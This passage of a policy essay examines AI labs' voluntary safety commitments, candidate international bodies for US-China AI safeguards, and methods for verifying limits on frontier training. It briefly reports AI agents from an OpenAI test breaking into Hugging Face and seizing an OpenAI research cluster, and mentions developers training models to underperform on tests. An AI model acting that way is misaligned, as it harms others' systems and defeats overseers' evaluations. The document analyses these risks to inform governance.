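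The old promise to pause was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the policy since its second version in 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They came to support the revision because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also welcomed its new risk reports, which cover some internal models. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

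Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits instead of presuming that any change is bad. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start if he had expected to be unable to revise it. His argument is fair in a young field, where a company may learn that a safeguard is useless. It is less reassuring to a competitor or foreign government that has slowed down because it relied on the promise, and that needs to know the company will keep it when doing so becomes inconvenient.

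Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though no written rule required it to. A company can therefore be more cautious than its policy requires, but outsiders can't rely on restraint it hasn't promised.

### Do the scores measure conduct?

Companies can object that public scoring measures what they disclose rather than what they do. Only one of the eight White House commitments required them to publish anything. A company that had excellent security but said nothing about it, to avoid helping thieves, would have scored zero for it. Wang and colleagues accept this objection, so their 53% is not an estimate of how many promises the companies kept.

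Disclosure scores can also be too high, because companies may overstate their safeguards. OpenAI had full marks for red-teaming at the end of 2024. In July 2026 it was testing dangerous hacking abilities without running the monitoring system it had already built. The study didn't cover internal monitoring, so the two facts don't conflict, but a high disclosure score doesn't prove that a company acts carefully.

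Some promises did change what companies built. To meet the requirements of its own policy, Anthropic developed filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on these safeguards in May 2025, and says some other companies have since adopted similar filters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic, and note that the frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. No one can know how much of this would have happened anyway, but compliance scores understate the effect of a voluntary practice that legislators later make compulsory.

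### Which promises held up

| Promise | Wording | Deadline | Who could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Clear | February 2025 | Anyone | 11 of 20 signatories on METR's early list |
| Label AI-made audio and images (White House) | Fairly clear, with an industry standard to follow | None | Anyone using the product | 84% average among companies that make such models |
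| Filter out help with chemical and biological weapons (Anthropic) | Detailed | When a model might need it | Outsiders, in part, by attacking the filters | In use since May 2025 |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Fairly clear | None | Almost nobody outside the company | 17% or 23% average |
| Withhold a model whose risks are intolerable (Seoul) | Each company sets its own threshold | None | Almost nobody outside the company | Four leading developers had weakened their own pause pledges by June 2026 |
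| Manage and test for risks (China) | Mostly vague | None | The industry alliance | Generic summaries of 43 practices |

Specific wording seems to help, but it isn't enough. The promise to reward people who report flaws was as clear as the one on labelling, yet companies scored an average of only 34% on it. Cost and self-interest matter too. All 16 White House signatories published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Anthropic kept to its early safeguards, which it had described in detail and could afford. It had left the later ones largely undefined, and it abandoned its promise to pause until they were in place before they were required.

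The Seoul deadline got companies to produce documents but did not ensure their quality. A deadline also does little to make companies keep a promise to hold back a dangerous model, because nobody knows in advance when such a model will be developed.

Formal agreements with government testers worked better than a general promise of access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at a 2023 summit to let governments test their models before release had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed memoranda with its American counterpart that gave it direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues gave only these two White House signatories the point for sharing information with government. They awarded it for the memoranda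 themselves, so it doesn't show what the testers learned or whether a company would have withheld a model on their advice.

Results also differed by company. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety group, averaged 74% on the White House commitments, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, and the September group 45%. All of them made nearly the same promises, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. The companies that volunteered first were probably already doing more of what they promised. A new promise such as the White House Accord is therefore likely to change the keenest signatories' behavior least, and outside checks are likely to be needed most for companies that sign reluctantly.

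## Which international institutions could carry the safeguards?

In a deal between the United States and China, each government would want some check on the other's companies. Someone would have to write the technical rules, test models, pass on warnings and respond when a company or government broke its commitments. Several international bodies already do part of this work for AI.

Five questions help in comparing the candidate institutions: whether the United States and China both take part, whether the body has technical skill and access to the best models, whether it can impose binding rules or penalties, whether it can keep secrets, and whether it can act quickly. A body that does well on one of these often does badly on another. For example, nearly 200 governments can give a rule more legitimacy than two can, but no company would tell all of them about an unrepaired flaw in banking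 software.

### The US-China channel

The US-China AI dialogue and the incident line involve only the two governments whose companies lead the field. This makes secrets easier to keep, and neither government has to wait for a third country to agree. The channel has no published staff or budget. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have published an account of that session.

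In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the dialogue to remain an exchange between technical experts, in which neither government gives anything up in return for the other's actions. Each would explain how it tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the other would adopt whatever it found useful. They contrast this with Chris McGuire's goal of agreements that would place some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's.

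An exchange of information is more likely than a bargain to survive a tariff dispute, because it contains no deal to break. It would suit testing methods and warnings about accidents. But it couldn't produce a slowdown, since neither government would hold its companies back unless the other promised to do the same.

Even exchanging information about safeguards can reveal too much. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests that the American and Chinese governments discuss how to organise red teams. He says they should not explain how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants American officials to work closely with developers to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets.

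### The network of government testers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has far more technical skill. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Germany are not members, although Germany is represented through the EU. OpenAI named Germany and India in September when it proposed building on the network.

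The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members dropped "safety" from the name in December 2025 and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They now focus on the science of measurement, which is easier to defend in Washington. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said the centre would use the network to advocate for US interests.

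In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, written for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose a test, how to get a model to perform at its best, which settings and scoring rules to use, and what records to keep.

Testing details, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change the result. Mythos, for example, completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. If the true chance of success is 30% per attempt, a tester who allows *k* attempts will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7^*k*, which is 30% for one attempt and 97% for ten. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it can carry out the attack. A US-China promise to block models that fail a test would first need guidance on these details.

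The network has no power over companies and appears to have no common budget. Its members have very unequal resources, and the British institute is far better funded than the American centre. Access to models depends on agreements between individual companies and governments. The US government could also shut out British testers at short notice with an export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June.

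China could use some of the network's work without joining. The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test data on weapons or successful ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. If members follow that advice, Chinese testers could apply the same methods to Chinese models. They already have some of the necessary skill. Singer reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found its results similar to his company's.

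A Chinese state research academy launched its own initiative in July to pool tests and benchmarks worldwide. If governments back different sets of tests, American and Chinese results will be harder to compare.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership. The two jobs it has taken on in AI are assessing the evidence and bringing governments together to discuss it. According to the UN, its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They presented a preliminary report in July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting's chairs counted delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers in their summary.

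The Dialogue has a joint secretariat drawn from the Secretary-General's office, the UN's technology office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), according to the UN (2026). But the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel has a three-year mandate (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

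The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That restraint may help governments that disagree about policy to accept the same facts. But an annual report is slow for this subject. The panel found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between reports.

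Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a model or give orders to a company. The Security Council could bind the United States or China only with their consent.

China and the United States also want different things from the UN. When asked in September whether talks with Washington were enough for global AI governance, China's foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It added that it was willing to talk to the United States as well. The United States took part in Geneva only at working level, and its speaker emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

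The UN can offer a common vocabulary. In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that this could consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports, and tests in several languages. Washington and Beijing need shared terms and compatible incident reports for their incident line, whoever writes them.

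### China's new organisation

On 16 July, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Eight more joined soon after. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes that WAICO is outside the UN system, although one of its stated purposes is to support the UN.

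SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran among WAICO's members, but not the United States, the EU, Japan or India. Participants in a Brookings discussion in July called WAICO more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African members, which is wrong, since 13 of its 37 members are African.

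They were more accurate about commitments. WAICO has a Council to make decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out, but it was still settling its leadership in August. Its priorities are to train people and share technology, match suppliers of AI with countries that want it, and support the UN's work. None of these involves inspecting models or punishing violations. The clearest offer to developing countries at the Shanghai conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses, described in CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

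China is the only WAICO member with several developers near the frontier. WAICO could therefore spread Chinese testing standards to countries that use Chinese models, which might do some good if the standards covered dangerous abilities as well as political content. It is a poor candidate to supervise a bargain between the United States and China because China founded and hosts it.

### The AI summits and the G7

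The United States and China have both attended the series of AI summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where they and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. South Korea hosted the next summit in May 2024, followed by France in February 2025 and India in February 2026. Agreement has not always lasted from one summit to the next. China signed the final declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused.

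Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). Switzerland wants to draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit after that, in 2028.

The summits have no permanent staff, so each host largely chooses the agenda. The emphasis has moved from safety at Bletchley Park to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi. Summits can set deadlines, as the Seoul summit did for companies' safety frameworks, but they can't test models or protect confidential information. The Geneva summit could serve as a similar deadline for the American and Chinese governments to define a reportable incident.

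The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has a more regular system for collecting information. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round in 2025. Reporting is voluntary, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

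Officials updated the questions in May 2026 and are encouraging companies to use the OECD's categories for AI incidents. But the G7's leaders did not mention the process in their statements when they met in Évian in June, even though the heads of several AI companies had joined them for lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that incident sharing was among the subjects under discussion. The categories may prove more useful than the questionnaire, because the American and Chinese governments could adopt them without joining anything.

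### Technical standards and the companies' forum

American and Chinese experts already write AI standards together, mainly in a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, where national bodies from both countries vote. In 2023 the committee published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. The ITU, a UN agency, is also working on benchmarks for testing models.

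These standards are voluntary, but a government can make them legally binding by writing them into its own rules. World Trade Organization rules encourage this by requiring members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Many companies and countries can take part in writing the standards, so the process suits definitions and testing procedures much better than secret information about attacks.

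Setting standards is also slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025. They approved the first one from their AI committee in the summer of 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the standards weren't ready. If a standard for today's AI agents took that long, companies would have stopped using the models it described by the time it was published.

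Six American companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, which is quicker and closer to the technology because its members have access to their own unreleased models. Its founders and charitable donors also set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research in 2023. The Forum can keep secrets among a few companies that already trust each other to some extent.

Competition law limits what the Forum's members can promise one another, and none of them is Chinese. The separate standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch by early 2027 could develop more detailed rules, but foreign governments would be unlikely to accept rules that America's leading companies enforced on themselves. The Forum is better suited to giving the American government early warnings, which officials could pass on to Beijing.

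### What other countries want

Most governments worry both about the dangers of frontier AI and about being left without it. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. In the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups, such as companies and researchers, ranked safety first.

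Governments of developing countries want computing power, data, training and a part in writing the rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for guaranteed access for them. These wishes can conflict with safeguards. Many users outside the United States and China rely on Chinese models with published weights because American services are too expensive or hard to get. If the two governments agreed to stop publishing the weights of powerful models, both criminals and these users would lose access.

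Richer allies of the United States are also worried about access. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare minerals, had 24 signatories after its June summit. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories have asked for reassurance about American models since the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. An agreement that let the two powers block dangerous models would make these countries even more dependent on decisions they don't take part in.

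Some governments have joined both camps. Kenya belongs to WAICO and the network of government testers, and Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and Pax Silica. Kenya could bring the network's testing methods to WAICO, since it is the only country in both camps that would hear about the network's work directly.

Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, has urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers don't control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Chatham House proposes coalitions that pool computing power or agree on common rules, and sees Britain as a possible organiser because it has strong safety research and talks to both Washington and Beijing. Such coalitions couldn't force the US or China to slow down, but they could make it more expensive to ignore shared standards if enough members required them of any company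 that wanted to sell there, as the EU already does with its own rules.

Other countries also need to know about accidents. A hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI model entered an Australian government health service in June.

### Would a new agency do better?

Amodei's September essay described several levels of global cooperation, which *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists as bans on certain dangerous uses, testing for acute risks, a global standards body, and perhaps limits on the speed of recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks any agreement must either have strong verification or be so limited that a violation wouldn't give one side a decisive military advantage. Proposals for a new agency mostly borrow from three existing systems.

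In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect and audit any project above a set level of capability or compute. The IAEA compares what governments say about their nuclear material with what its own inspectors find, which no other body described here does.

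Nuclear safeguards are an imperfect model for AI, partly because inspectors can weigh uranium to check that none is missing, but someone can copy a model's weights in minutes and leave the original in place. The politics may be a bigger obstacle, because an AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept full inspections, but these two, as recognised nuclear powers, accept inspections only voluntarily and at civilian sites.

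**Aviation safety.** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, national regulators apply them to airlines and aircraft makers, and ICAO audits the regulators. ICAO can't fine anyone, but other countries can penalize a badly regulated country by restricting its flights. In 2021, for example, the American regulator downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the regulator restored the rating in 2023.

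*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. Member countries would refuse AI products from countries without a certificate. This would let China and the United States keep foreign inspectors away from most of their laboratories.

An aircraft has to land somewhere, so the destination country can enforce aviation rules, but a model with published weights can cross a border as an ordinary download. A trade penalty also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI. Aviation regulators know far more about why aircraft crash than anyone knows about why a model misbehaves, so a certificate for an AI model would mean much less than one for an aircraft.

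**Financial standards.** The Basel Committee brings together bank regulators from 28 jurisdictions, including the United States and China, to agree on rules such as how much capital banks must hold. It has no legal power, so members apply the rules through their own laws, which avoids the need for a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a related model in which the US-China talks could grow into a wider network of specialised regulators, though they would keep it strictly non-regulatory.

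Such a committee could be small, discreet and fairly quick. However, the Basel Committee's members had the power to supervise banks before they met. No American regulator has comparable authority over frontier AI, so an American representative could agree to a rule and then be unable to apply it. Even regulators with that authority can be late. Basel's latest major reforms were due to start in January 2023, but American regulators didn't propose their version until that July.

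The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, also exerts international pressure without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks then treat those countries more cautiously. This works best against countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. The organisation suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country. A list of countries with unsafe AI would have even less effect on the United States or China, since most of the world depends on their models and chips.

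Of the three, a committee of regulators would be the easiest to set up, if Congress first gave an American agency the authority to regulate frontier models. A new body with its own powers is unlikely while Trump is president, because he opposes international regulation.

### Thirteen years to begin drafting

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long a global agreement can take when every participant has to consent. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, took up the subject in 2013. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules for weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves.

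The agreement on autonomous weapons gave government experts two years to prepare a text and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

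An agreement had broad support. In October, 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee to negotiate one. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 in favour of binding rules. The United States and Russia opposed such rules. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference changed it to "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that the reluctant states include those that already have the technology.

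The same would probably happen with frontier AI, where the technology is concentrated in even fewer countries. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could leave the consensus forum and write one among themselves, but a treaty on frontier models without the United States and China would not cover about 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's count.

The delay is also long compared with the pace of the technology. If agents' capacity for software tasks keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow roughly 11- to 64-fold over the experts' two years.

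Simpler safeguards will probably take less than thirteen years, however. Armed forces expect to gain from autonomous weapons, while neither the US nor the Chinese government gains much from hiding a runaway agent that could be mistaken for an attack. The two governments agreed on the incident line within a week by leaving out the threshold, the staff and the response, which usually take longest to negotiate. A small group can agree quickly on a principle, but the details still require technical work and political attention.

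### How the work could be divided

The table compares the existing bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Body | US and China both take part? | Skill and access to models | Power to bind or punish | Can it keep secrets? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Yes | Depends on who attends | Only what the two governments accept | Good, if they trust each other | Potentially hours for a warning; the line is not known to be working |
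| Network of government testers | US only | High skill; access varies by member | None | Fairly good | Months for guidance |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Yes, but the US at a low level | Scientific skill; no right to inspect | None | Poor | Yearly |
| WAICO | China only | Mostly Chinese skill; no known access | None over companies | Untested | Still setting up |
| AI summits | Usually | Borrowed from host and guests | None | Poor | Roughly yearly |
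| G7-OECD reporting | US only | Relies on companies' answers | None | Meant for publication | Periodic reports |
| Technical standards bodies | Yes | High skill; little access | Only through national law or contracts | Poor | Usually years |
| Frontier Model Forum | American companies only | Very high among members | Very little | Good among members | Potentially days |

Governments could divide several functions among these bodies without founding a new one. The US-China line should carry urgent warnings, because it reaches the governments that need them and can keep details private. The network of testers could pass a less sensitive version of the warnings to other countries that might be affected. The Frontier Model Forum could be one source of information on the American side.

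The same network is the best place to develop tests. Publishing the methods would let Chinese institutes try them on Chinese models, and the US and China could compare results in their bilateral dialogue where both were willing. Once a test no longer changes every few months, ISO and IEC could turn it into a formal standard. The UN panel could assess the wider evidence, and the UN and WAICO could help poorer countries train their own experts. Summits would be useful mainly for giving the other institutions a deadline.

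National governments and the EU would still have to impose penalties, since none of the international bodies can penalize a developer. This arrangement could support incident warnings and common tests within a year or two if Washington and Beijing gave it enough staff. It would not support a shared slowdown, because none of the eight bodies has inspectors whom both governments would admit to their leading laboratories. For that, the United States and China would have to inspect each other or create a new body whose inspectors both would admit.

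## How could rivals check that an agreement is kept?

Neither the US nor China is likely to hold back its companies unless it can check whether the other is doing the same. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice-President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might carry on (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). In the earlier payoff example for two companies, verification raises *q*, the chance of catching a violator. How much it can raise *q* depends on what the two sides have promised.

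### Four promises and how to break them

A government that had promised to report incidents could hide one or describe a serious failure as minor. The other side might still find out if the incident did damage elsewhere, because the victim would notice. Hugging Face reported the July break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. But when the same agents took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters, no outside victim could report the incident. If OpenAI had kept quiet, only an employee, an embedded evaluator or a spy could have revealed it. An inspector can therefore prove that a government hid a particular incident, but not that it has reported them all.

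A developer that had promised to test its models before release could give the testers a weaker model than the one it sells. Testers can guard against this with a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight changes. If the model on sale has a different hash from the one they tested, the developer has switched them. Anyone can calculate the hash of published weights, but if the weights are unpublished, someone has to calculate it on the developer's servers. A developer could also train the model it sells to do badly on the tests, which is much harder to detect.

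A ban on certain uses, such as designing biological weapons, is difficult to check because the banned work may need very little equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on two ordinary servers with eight 80-gigabyte chips each. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (RAND working paper, 2025) that small-scale work could go undetected within the margin of error of outside sensors. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could monitor use more closely if powerful models never left a few guarded data centres. Developers would then have to stop publishing the weights of such models.

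A limit on the pace of training is the hardest promise to verify. Training a frontier model leaves more physical evidence than using one in secret, but inspectors would have to account for nearly all of a country's large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four claims: the developer did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, the declared data centres did nothing else, and no large data centres are hidden. A violator has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors had a 90% chance of finding a hidden data centre but only a 30% chance of spotting a false declaration, a violator would lie in the declaration.

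### Finding the chips

Many of the current ideas appear in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough records to prove to an inspector which training run had produced the snapshot. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. The plan excluded consumer devices.

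Tracking would have to start with existing chips. Each country would declare how many it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare the declaration with sales records. They would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips would be registered at the factory.

Checking is easier because only a few companies control key steps in making advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, that three companies make the fast memory they need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. However, Chinese-made chips already account for a large share of AI chips sold in China, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

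Existing chips are a bigger problem. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research will trace many of the rest, but that around a million will remain unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. The best clue is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and gives off nearly all of it as heat, so it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. These look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling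 as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, which draw much the same power day and night, while an ordinary office uses far less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so a steady load of 10 megawatts gives inspectors a reason to visit but doesn't prove that anyone is training AI. Inspectors would also need the local utility to share its records, which a government hiding a site would be unlikely to allow.

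### How hard would it be to hide a training run?

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10²⁷ operations. The number of chips it needs is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*),

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. If each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then

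*N* = 10²⁷ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips.

The site draws about 400 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and cooling. That is forty times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a site. To hide it, the developer would have to disguise the buildings, the cooling and the power supply, and keep the builders and suppliers quiet.

A developer willing to spend 300 days on the same run would need fewer chips, about 97,000, and 135 megawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule out that a government could hide one with a serious effort. Chip records alone would not show whether a hidden site exists, since 290,000 chips fit easily within the million or so that may remain unaccounted for.

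A government could also build data centers underground or under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether underwater sites can work at the scale frontier training requires, and that researchers have not seriously studied how easy they would be to detect. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build them, so a government that hired one would increase the number of people who might reveal the project.

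Splitting the work is easier, because improvements in distributed training allow several data centres to train one model together. The developer could divide its 290,000 chips among 58 sites with 5,000 each. Every site would draw about 7 megawatts, less than satellites can reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, since tracking can show that chips are missing even if nobody knows where they are.

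Much also depends on the size of run that the agreement forbids. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller runs.

| Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Could satellites reliably find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ (the EU's threshold) | 2,900 | 4 MW | No |
| 10²⁴ (the strictest limit in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare) | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

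More efficient training methods have the same effect as moving down the table. If researchers get the same ability from a tenth of the operations, a model that once needed 400 megawatts needs 40. An agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold to cover the same dangers, until the forbidden runs were too small to find. Governments could try to delay this by restricting research into better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways of checking such restrictions, including methods for finding covert projects and monitoring high-risk organisations. But experiments on a new method can be much smaller than a frontier training run, so they would be harder to find.

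A country that stole a frontier model would need enough chips to run it, but no training run. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's output, takes less training than developing the same abilities from scratch. Counting chips would not reveal either method. Inspectors with access to a data centre might notice a model with no declared training history running there, or one being trained on text from another company's model. Otherwise, the main defence is for developers to protect their weights and block suspicious users.

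### Checking what declared chips are doing

A violator may not need a secret site, because it can hide training among the ordinary work of a declared data centre. A data centre that runs AI models for millions of users has the chips for training, and it looks the same from outside whichever it is doing.

Power use can distinguish training from ordinary use. When thousands of chips train a model in step, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power use rises and falls in a pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could detect such training within work that the operator had declared as ordinary use. The best evasion method it tested was still undetected after a day in about one run in seven, but needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. In the example above, the developer would need about 560,000 chips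 for 100 days, or its 290,000 chips for 193 days. The finding covers only training in step, so a developer that found an efficient way to train without keeping its chips in step might evade detection more easily.

Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text of users' questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. The limit would also be effective against training spread over many sites, and inspectors wouldn't have to see the developer's code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes recording the traffic on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside, as evidence of how its chips have been used.

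Some checks could be built into the chips. To check a chip's location, a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server in Seoul within five milliseconds, round trip, can be at most 500 kilometres away. That rules out Beijing, which is about 950 kilometres from Seoul. A slow connection can only make a chip look farther away than it is. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another computer at the declared location could then answer for the chip.

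Chips could also keep signed records of their work, showing for instance which code and data produced a given model. This would give inspectors the clearest view of all, but they would have to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that current hardware can be trusted, because individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading chipmakers, and the makers can't always repair a flaw after they have sold the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also each have to trust chips designed in the other's country.

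Inspectors can avoid some of this by repeating part of a declared training run on computers they trust:

1. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and keeps the code, data and settings for each segment of the run.
2. It commits itself to these files before it knows which ones the inspector will choose, for example by handing over their hashes.
3. The inspector picks some segments at random and loads the weights from the start of each.
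4. The inspector repeats the training and compares the result with the weights the developer saved at the end. Small differences are normal, but a large one suggests that the developer didn't do the work it declared.

A developer that used 5% of its chip time on a secret project would have to invent results for that 5%. If it has invented a share *f* of its segments and the inspector repeats *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 5%, repeating 60 segments gives a 95% chance of finding one.

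Repeating parts of a frontier model's training takes a lot of computing. If the developer divided the run of 10²⁷ operations into 10,000 segments, repeating 60 of them would occupy 5,000 chips for about five weeks. Shorter segments would reduce the computing needed. Dishonest developers may also find ways to produce files that pass the test without doing the work, a problem researchers have not completely solved. The check also would not reveal work that the developer never declared. To detect undeclared work, inspectors would have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done in the time, or with the electricity they used.

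### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors can do some of this work without new technology by counting chips, checking seals and cameras, and looking for rooms that don't appear on the plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would include visits at short notice and taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible.

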